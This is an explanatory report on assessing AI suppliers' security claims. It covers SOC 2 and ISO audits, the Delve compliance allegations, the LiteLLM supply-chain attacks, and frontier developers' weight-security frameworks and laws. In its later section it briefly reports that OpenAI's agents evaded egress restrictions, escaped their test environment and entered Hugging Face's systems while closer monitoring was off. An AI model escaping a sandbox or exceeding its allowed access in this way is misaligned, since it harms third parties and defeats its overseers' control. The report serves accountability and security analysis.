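Unlike an attorney general, a buyer can't subpoena a supplier's internal records. To judge how well the supplier protects its AI product, the buyer usually has to start with auditors' certificates and the claims in the sales material.

### What auditors examine

Software companies in the United States most often show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. The supplier describes its system and lists its security controls, for example that managers review access rights every quarter. An independent accounting firm then gives its opinion on them, called an attestation. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

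ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is one for managing the development and use of AI. Under either standard, a company has to identify its risks, decide how to deal with them, assign responsibility and review the results. An outside certification body audits this work.

| Document | What the auditor examines | Who issues it | Time covered |
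|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls are suitably designed | Licensed accounting firm | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether they are suitably designed and also worked | Licensed accounting firm | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | Certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI risks | Certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

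Each document applies only to the products, offices or systems named in its scope, and none requires the auditor to attack the model. A supplier could list "we test every model against prompt injection before release" as one of its controls. The auditor would then check the records to see whether the tests took place. The supplier could still pass if nine out of ten attacks succeeded, because the control requires a test but not a good result.

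Even a proper report can be narrow. METR, one of the organisations that examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, has published a Type I report on the platform it uses to test AI models. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) contains an opinion from the accounting firm Insight Assurance on the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025. The firm signed it four and a half months later, on 16 December. The scope excludes developers' sandboxes and the controls of Amazon, which hosts the platform. The auditor also assumed that METR's controls worked and that Amazon applied its own, and warned that people can make mistakes or get around controls, and that controls can become inadequate as conditions change. These limits are normal for a Type I report, but a badge on a sales page doesn't show them.

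### LiteLLM's certificates and the accusations against Delve

In March 2025, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* (2025) listed SOC 2 Type I and ISO 27001 as "Certified". LiteLLM also promised a Type II certificate by 15 April, although a company can't know an audit's result before it ends. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the company was advertising both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits, had handled the earlier certification, according to a TechCrunch report cited by TechInformed.

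Days before the attack, an anonymous Delve customer had accused the start-up of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company gave customers ready-made records of board meetings that never happened, wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, and relied on audit firms that approved them without real checks. DeepDelver's own company could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work. When the process ended, the page still listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that the company had never done. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

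Delve denied the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that licensed auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the final reports. Delve describes its pre-filled documents as templates for customers to correct, and attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls.

Standard controls can explain similar descriptions but not identical test results, because one company may have been late with an access review while another had an unencrypted laptop. Delve also says that customers can edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That is normal if the draft contains only the supplier's description of its own system. If it also contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges, the audit would not be independent.

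In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced free repeat audits, the removal of audit firms that did not meet Delve's standards, and a halt to automation involved in auditors' work. He did not admit fraud, and he accused the anonymous critic of stealing data and mixing it with fabricated claims. However, removing audit firms is hard to reconcile with Delve's earlier assurance that its network consisted of established, independent firms. The complaint that someone stole an audit-tracking spreadsheet also implies that at least this document was genuine.

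The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The article quotes one of Delve's founders describing this as "parting ways". WeMoral reports that a class action followed. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes law firms investigating a data breach at the AI company Mercor, and links the breach to Delve and the attack on LiteLLM. Captain Compliance promotes another compliance company, so it has an interest in the story. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have made a public finding on the accusations against Delve.

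LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek new certification for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. It chose Vanta, another compliance company, and planned to find independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). By September the SOC 2 report was ready, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. This announcement calls the recertification complete but does not name the auditor, give the period covered or mention ISO 27001.

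In late November, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* listed only SOC 2 Type II under audits and certificates, although a LiteLLM sales page has also advertised ISO 27001. The company says it has an information security management system, which is what ISO 27001 covers, but a company can have one without an outside audit. A buyer who needs ISO 27001 should ask LiteLLM for a current certificate.

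### Would a sound certificate have prevented the attacks?

Nobody has publicly established whether LiteLLM's original certificates were sound. The accusations concern Delve's methods in general, and a company can have good controls even if nobody checked them properly. Scape, another Delve customer, made this point in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) and added that it was confident in its own security. But customers ask for an audit so that they don't have to rely on a supplier's own view of its security.

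Even a sound certificate might not have prevented the March attack, in which a poisoned security scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials. SOC 2 covers access and outside tools, so a careful auditor could have noticed weaknesses in how the company managed them. But SOC 2 doesn't specifically require a company to keep its scanner on a fixed version or to separate its build steps. The supplier chooses its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they are adequate for fairly general criteria. Apostol also argues, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, that audits set a baseline but do not in themselves stop malware that arrives through other people's software.

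The part that failed may also have been outside the scope. A report that covered only LiteLLM's hosted service, which the March attack did not affect, could have been entirely accurate and still given users no information about the packages they download.

The October attack is better evidence because LiteLLM had a new SOC 2 report by then. The attack began with the key that staff exposed in May and never revoked.

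An audit could easily have missed this mistake, even if it covered May, because auditors usually check a sample of records. If LiteLLM had 300 credentials on its revocation list and the auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of picking the one that still worked would be about 8%. The auditor would have had to check 150 to have an even chance of finding it.

The two attacks show that a certificate doesn't guarantee protection, but not how much good audits help in general. Measuring that would require comparing break-ins at audited companies with those at similar companies without audits.

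### Results of the Secure by Design pledge

CISA's Secure by Design pledge relies on companies' own promises. It began in May 2024 with seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords, fewer flaws of common types, and a public policy for people who report vulnerabilities. Companies that signed promised to work towards measurable progress within a year and to publish how they achieved it. The pledge encourages companies that fall short to explain their difficulties to CISA.

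Little is known about the pledge's results. Several companies have published progress reports, but each chose its own measures, and the pledge does not require an outside audit. A company might report that 90% of its administrators now use multi-factor login. If the figure had been 60% a year earlier, that would be a real improvement, but the pledge might not have caused it, since customers and insurers were also asking for multi-factor login. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need comparable figures from before and after signing, and from companies that never signed.

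A buyer can still use the pledge by asking a supplier what progress it has made on each goal. A signature alone is weaker evidence than a SOC 2 Type II report, because the pledge doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its work. The goals also cover ordinary software security and don't include resistance to prompt injection.

### The case for certificates

Critics argue that companies treat certificates as a formality, and Oliver complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise". The company under audit also chooses and pays the auditor, so it may prefer a firm that is fast and undemanding. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's price for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. A buyer who saw such an offer would have reason to ask how much testing the money could pay for.

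There is a good case for certificates as a check on basic security. An honest audit sets a minimum standard, because the supplier has to write down its controls, keep records and show them to an outsider. It also spares each customer from repeating the same checks. LLM Gateway, which sells a service similar to LiteLLM's, tells buyers that its Type II report can replace a questionnaire process that takes months. A small firm couldn't carry out such an inspection itself, so without a certificate there would often be no check at all.

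Certificates also assign responsibility. The supplier's managers sign a statement about their system and a named accounting firm signs an opinion, so customers know whom to hold to account if either is false. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that customers who relied on flawed certificates may themselves face liability and regulatory action.

A supplier that puts its claims in writing can also be punished if they are false, though enforcement has been mixed. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, after Russian spies used its software to enter customers' networks. In 2024, a judge allowed the SEC to pursue its fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the court focused on specific assertions, including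 those about access controls, passwords and network monitoring. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security. The settlement bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires regular reviews by an outside assessor.

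States are now using consumer protection law against AI companies too. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies over the Grok chatbot. They allege that the companies called their safeguards effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. The cases concern safety rather than protection against attackers, and no court has ruled on them. If the states win, the same reasoning could apply to claims that a product resists prompt injection.

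Enforcement works best against specific statements. A prosecutor can compare "we encrypt all customer data" with the company's systems, but "security-first" is so vague that a court may dismiss it as ordinary sales talk.

### A sales sentence taken apart

Suppose Maria, the accountant, is considering a new mail assistant. The supplier advertises it as "security-first, SOC 2 certified, blocks 99% of prompt injections". Each claim in this invented advertisement needs different evidence.

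| Claim | Document to ask for | Question to put | Answer that should worry her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Security-first" | The release policy and the record of a release that security delayed | Who can stop a release, and when did someone last do so? | "Security is part of our culture", with no example |
| "SOC 2 certified" | The full report, including the auditor's opinion and any exceptions | Is it Type II, what period does it cover, and is the mail assistant in scope? | A badge or a web page instead of the report |
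| "Blocks prompt injections" | A description of the attacks tested and of what counted as blocked | Did the tests include instructions hidden in incoming mail, and what could the assistant still do if one got through? | "Nothing gets through" |
| "99%" | The complete test report | Who carried out the attacks, what did they know about the defence, and how many tries did they get? | "We used a public list of attacks", with no other tests |

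"SOC 2 certified" is imprecise, because a SOC 2 audit ends with an auditor's opinion rather than a pass mark. An auditor who finds a serious problem can give a qualified opinion, and the supplier will still have a SOC 2 report. Maria should read the exceptions as well as the opinion, because they list the controls that failed in testing. Suppliers often ask for a confidentiality agreement first, which is reasonable, but refusing to show the report at all is unreasonable, since prospective customers are among its normal readers. METR's auditor, for example, names them among the intended users.

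Suppose the supplier sends Maria a Type II report for the year to September 2025. It covers the company's website and billing system but excludes the mail assistant. The auditor checked 25 former employees and found that three had kept their access for more than a month after leaving. The 99% figure comes from a test in which the supplier's own staff tried 1,000 published attacks and the filter stopped 990. When asked about "security-first", the supplier can't name a release it delayed.

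An accurate version of the sentence would be: "Our website and billing system, but not the mail assistant, had a SOC 2 Type II audit for the year to September 2025. In our own test, the assistant's filter stopped 990 of 1,000 published attacks." Maria has no independent evidence about the product she wants to buy, and the audit is more than a year old, though none of this proves that the assistant is unsafe. She also has reason to ask who can read her clients' mail, because 12% of the former employees in the sample had kept their access.

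A buyer can check some things without the supplier's help. State accountancy boards in the United States keep public registers of licensed firms, and the online register IAF CertSearch lists many ISO certificates. These checks can expose an invented auditor or certificate, but they can't show how carefully a real auditor worked. To judge that, the buyer can look in the audit report for details specific to the supplier, such as named systems, test dates and exceptions.

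Before signing, Maria should ask the supplier to write its important claims into the contract, and to commit to telling her promptly about any breach and giving her new audit and test reports each year. If the supplier advertises 99% but won't put the test conditions in the contract, she should give the figure little weight. Whatever the supplier answers, she should restrict what the assistant can send and to whom.

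## Comparing AI developers' security promises with the evidence

The supplier of Maria's mail assistant probably runs it on another company's model, so her clients' mail also depends on how well that company protects itself. The leading AI developers publish security promises, usually in frameworks that call for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if the company says when the protection starts, which attackers it should stop and who checks it.

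### What six developers promise

The table covers promises about a developer's own systems, especially its model weights. The first two rows draw on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The exclusions for Anthropic and the levels for Google DeepMind come from AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices, and describe earlier versions of those companies' frameworks.

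| Developer | When the promise applies | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Most attackers | State programmes that target the company, about ten groups with similar resources, many insiders |
| OpenAI | Californian or EU law covers the model | Insiders; no outside attackers named | None named |
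| Google DeepMind | A model reaches one of several dangerous abilities | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | At SL4, states' top-priority operations |
| Meta (2025) | The company rates a model's risk "high" or "critical" | None named | None named |
| xAI (2025) | At all times | Motivated attackers other than states | States |
| Z.AI (2024) | At all times | Insiders; no outside attackers named | None named |

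Anthropic's policy promises to maintain or improve the company's existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, regardless of what other developers do. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level that should stop routine operations by leading state agencies. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

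OpenAI's document describes many controls, but insiders are the only attackers it names. The company encrypts weights, requires more than one person to approve access, screens staff and limits outgoing traffic. A reader can't tell whether these measures are meant to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence agency or neither. The document is a public summary of a framework that OpenAI keeps for European purposes, and the full version may be more specific.

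The three remaining companies promised less. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Z.AI, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu, agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights when it signed a set of international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Z.AI publishes the weights of many of its models, so that promise matters mainly before release.

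### Who checks

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous its models are and what it does to reduce the risks. An outside reviewer has to examine the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions are met.

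The first condition is demanding, and models that fall well short of it could still be worth stealing. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. In the policy's example, better methods and more hardware multiply effective computing power by nine in a normal year, so at double the pace they would multiply it by about 81.

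Once a review is required, its rules are fairly strong. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything that the public version leaves out, and they can publish their disagreements. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this check doesn't cover whether the procedures worked.

OpenAI relies on SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification and tests by outside firms, and says that it "may" consult independent experts on a model's risks. It has since promised more. In September 2026, it published rules for letting independent auditors investigate incidents, and in November it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to attack its own defences. The announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for setting "an important example", but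 this praise is much less useful as evidence than a list of the researchers' findings would be.

AI Lab Watch found no arrangements for transparency or accountability in Google DeepMind's framework. The framework also presents its security levels as recommendations, so the company could ignore one without breaking a promise.

### Promises that changed before they fell due

Anthropic has twice relaxed a security promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. On 14 May 2025, according to its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), it changed a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, the company announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4.

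AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard. Anthropic called the change minor, but it matters more than that because a company that is weak against insiders is also weak against many outsiders, who can gain an employee's access by taking over the employee's account.

The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised a future standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from theft by states once AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The new policy made protection at about SL4 a recommendation for the industry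 and made the pause conditional on what competitors do.

Anthropic's reason is that the public's risk depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one for accepting poorer protection against theft, because a stolen model adds to the risk Anthropic wants to reduce, whatever its rivals do. Strict security does slow research, however, and the argument applies to that delay.

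Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on publicly. It has met at least one of these goals. In April it reported that it had launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security, and it set more detailed goals for them. It has also reported small failures of its own, such as finishing an evaluation three days late. These reports show that the company tracks its performance, though a three-day delay is easier to admit than a serious failure.

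OpenAI's case is different because the company left part of its promise undefined. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, defined a "High" security standard but left the "Critical" one for later. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that the framework no longer suited its models and that the company was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber ability. OpenAI added safeguards for Astra, but outsiders could not compare them with a standard set in advance.

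All three companies' older frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor did not use similar ones. AI Lab Watch quotes the clauses, and OpenAI's is the strictest. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model, publicly admit that it is lowering its safeguards, and stay more protective than the rival. Readers can at least check the admission. Google DeepMind writes only that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

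### From stated intent to a record under attack

Public evidence about security becomes stronger as the company loses control over the result:

1. **A statement of intent** costs little, and the company can withdraw it.
2. **A described control** is specific enough for an employee or auditor to contradict. "We take access seriously" is not, but "two people must approve any access to the weights" is.
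3. **An internal test** shows that someone tried to break the control. The company still chooses the attack and decides whether to publish the result.
4. **An outside audit with a published result** takes both choices at least partly out of its hands.
5. **A record under real attack** involves opponents whom the company didn't choose. It is the best evidence, provided that the company detects the attacks and discloses them.

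The next table places each developer's best public evidence of protection on this scale.

| Developer | Evidence | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists of approved software and limits on outgoing traffic | Described control |
| OpenAI, weights | Encryption, approval by several people, access logs | Described control |
| OpenAI, monitoring of agents | Tests of new monitors on the July 2026 incident | Internal test |
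| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels | Statement of intent |
| Meta | Restricted access for the riskiest models | Statement of intent |
| xAI | Claim to withstand attackers other than states | Statement of intent |
| Z.AI | Commitment to invest in protection | Statement of intent |

Outside auditors carry out OpenAI's SOC 2 audits, and its main rivals hold similar certificates. These don't raise a company's position in the table, because the public can't read the results and a certificate doesn't show whether anyone tried to steal the model weights. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives the result of such an attempt.

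OpenAI's monitoring ranks higher than its other measures partly because of how much extra computing the company says it uses. Constantin reports that classifiers now examine a model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing needed, and OpenAI requires them for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company is unlikely to use that much extra computing just to appear secure, although outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the figure.

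A developer can also be good at security and publish little about it. Google has defended large systems against state hackers for many years. Its low rank in the table reflects what its AI framework discloses, not how hard its model weights are to steal.

### Outside estimates of the level reached

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article from Attack Surface AI, frontier companies have reached roughly SL3, which is enough to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. AI Lab Watch thought the measures in OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. The first estimate describes what companies do and the second describes what a document requires, so both could be true. Neither critic tested any company's defences.

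Anthropic's controls show why a single security level can mislead. The company allows only approved software to run on its machines, which RAND lists among the measures for SL4. It also limits outgoing traffic, but through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit. But its own standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, whom a system at SL3 should be able to stop. A thief needs only the weakest route, so rating a company by its strongest controls will overstate its level.

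AI Lab Watch mainly objects that even the promised security levels are too low. If a model that greatly speeds up AI research can be stolen immediately, its developer can't slow down for safety without being overtaken by the thief. But SL5 takes about two years to prepare, and no company wants to bear its cost alone. AI Lab Watch therefore asked developers to say what security they would consider right if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it.

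Anthropic's new policy partly does this, by including recommendations that the company doesn't promise to follow. This is more honest than making a promise the company expects to drop, but it also makes falling short easier, since nobody can accuse Anthropic of breaking a recommendation. How much the public loses from the change depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure, and the May 2025 footnote is a reason to doubt that it would have.

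Broader reviews add less about security. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which shows that the practice has spread but not that it works. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has a panel of experts grade developers on public documents and the companies' survey answers. In its December 2025 index, no company scored above a C+. Because the grades depend on disclosure, a company with strong defences that revealed little about them would get a poor grade, and the panel could miss a serious weakness that nobody had reported.

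### Breaches beside the earlier statements

Attack Surface AI lists three lapses at Anthropic within two months. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company announced it would restrict the model to selected defenders.

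Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, first published in 2024, included separate permissions for each role, regular audits of its cloud systems and temporary access to model weights with minimal permissions. None of the three lapses is known to have exposed weights, so they don't show that Anthropic broke its promise about weight theft. The April case does suggest a weakness in Anthropic's control over who uses a restricted model. It came through a trusted outsider, so stronger protection for the weights file would not have prevented it.

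OpenAI's framework states, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions, left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The statement may still have been true, since the restrictions existed, but readers can't judge from it how hard anyone had tried to defeat them.

The framework also says that OpenAI's environments are "continuously monitored". A monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the company was not running its closer monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The promise of continuous monitoring therefore did not mean that someone was watching the model's behaviour. Three months before the incident, OpenAI had also set out plans to prevent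 unauthorised access to its models, data and systems, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

Customer data has leaked by simpler routes. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database online containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some API users from Mixpanel, which analysed OpenAI's web traffic. Frameworks about catastrophic risk hardly cover such leaks, although ordinary customers are most likely to notice them.

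These incidents don't show which companies are more secure. Anthropic and OpenAI attract more attackers and journalists than most developers, and OpenAI published a technical report that others might not have written. A developer with no known breaches may have good security, but it may also have been lucky, attracted little interest, or not disclosed its breaches.

### Laws that let someone check

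California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report serious incidents, to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow that framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, that is about a millionth of the company's value, so the publicity and the investigation would probably hurt it more than the fine would.

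SB 53 holds each company to its own framework rather than to a set level of security, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A prosecutor could test a promise that two people approve every access to the model weights, but could do little with OpenAI's statement that access is "tightly managed". The law does make it harder for companies to change their frameworks quietly. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

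The EU's AI Act goes further and imposes its own duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must provide adequate cyber security for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The duty began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

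"Adequate" is also vague, so a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to name the attackers their protection should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds Meta. The Commission's AI Office can see more of a signatory's framework than the public does, so OpenAI can leave outside attackers unnamed in its public summary and still comply. Customers have to trust that the Office reads the full version critically.

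New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A short deadline makes a promise easier to check, because the regulator learns of a failure while the records are recent.

OpenAI wants national rules for frontier AI. In June 2026, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a US framework based on the emerging agreement among state laws, with a stronger federal institute for testing models. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls for governments to enact security requirements. These would apply to developers, to companies that run models or build products on them, and to users, each for the systems they control. The document cites the Hugging Face incident, three months earlier, as a reason for stronger standards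 across the industry.

Binding rules would ease the problem that Anthropic and AI Lab Watch both describe, since no company would fall behind by paying for security that its rivals also have to buy. But OpenAI's call for such rules is still only a statement of intent about its own security, and it doesn't need a law to publish which outside attackers its defences should stop. Spreading duties to users and "the industry" also draws attention away from the fact that the incident began inside one company.

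Writing such a law would take more than adopting the list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the June proposal, argues that the proposal's obligations must be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, regulators can't usefully compare companies' reports until someone has settled how to measure the risks. Similarly, a requirement to reach SL4 would mean little without people qualified to decide whether a company had reached it.

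### What developers could safely publish

Developers reply that details help attackers. Anthropic gives this reason for describing its controls only in general terms, and its policy allows it to remove information that others could exploit. This is true of some details. An attacker who knows the exact limit on outgoing traffic can stay just below it, and one who knows which employees can approve access can try to bribe them.

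The risk of helping attackers is a much less convincing reason to withhold test results. Security testers already assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. The SL5 Task Force published 43 controls for protection against the most capable states. Anthropic has disclosed that it plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders, which still works if nobody knows where the bait is. A company that can disclose such a plan can also disclose which attackers its defences stopped in its last outside test.

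| A developer could publish | It should keep private |
|---|---|
| Which attackers its defences should stop, and which they should not | The names of staff who can reach the weights |
| How many outside testers tried to copy the weights, what access they began with and how far they got | Their methods, until the company has repaired the flaws |
| The time from the first alert to the shutdown of a test | The activity that sets off an alert |
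| How many exceptions to its security policy it granted | Which systems the exceptions affect |

A company may fear that admitting a weakness invites attacks. It can reduce that risk by waiting to publish until the weakness is repaired, with a fixed deadline so that it can't delay indefinitely. A weakness that takes years to fix, such as a building without shielding, is harder to disclose safely. The company could tell a regulator about it at once and publish only the class of attacker it can't yet stop. Customers can't find this out for themselves, though the most capable attackers probably can.

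The developers' other reply is that a breach doesn't prove negligence. This is true, but a breach can still be evidence of it. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 40% chance. One breach raises the probability that a company is careless from 50% to 80%, and breaches in two separate years raise it to 94%. But if a careful company is so famous that extra attacks raise its chance of a breach to 40% too, a breach there wouldn't help show whether the company is careful.

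Customers therefore need to know how the breach happened. A company has a good excuse if it lost data to a new flaw that nobody could have found, but a weaker one if it let a test continue after an alert or left monitoring off because it misjudged a model. In OpenAI's case, the public knows these facts largely because the company published them, so a disclosure that looks bad can also be a reason to trust the company's later disclosures.

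AI Lab Watch acknowledges that even a willing developer can't easily prove its security to the public. The practical answer is to give outside reviewers the sensitive details and let them publish a conclusion, much as auditors do with accounts. Anthropic's policy includes a procedure for this and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review at any time. The trust could request a review now of how Anthropic protects its model weights, before any model can replace the company's researchers.
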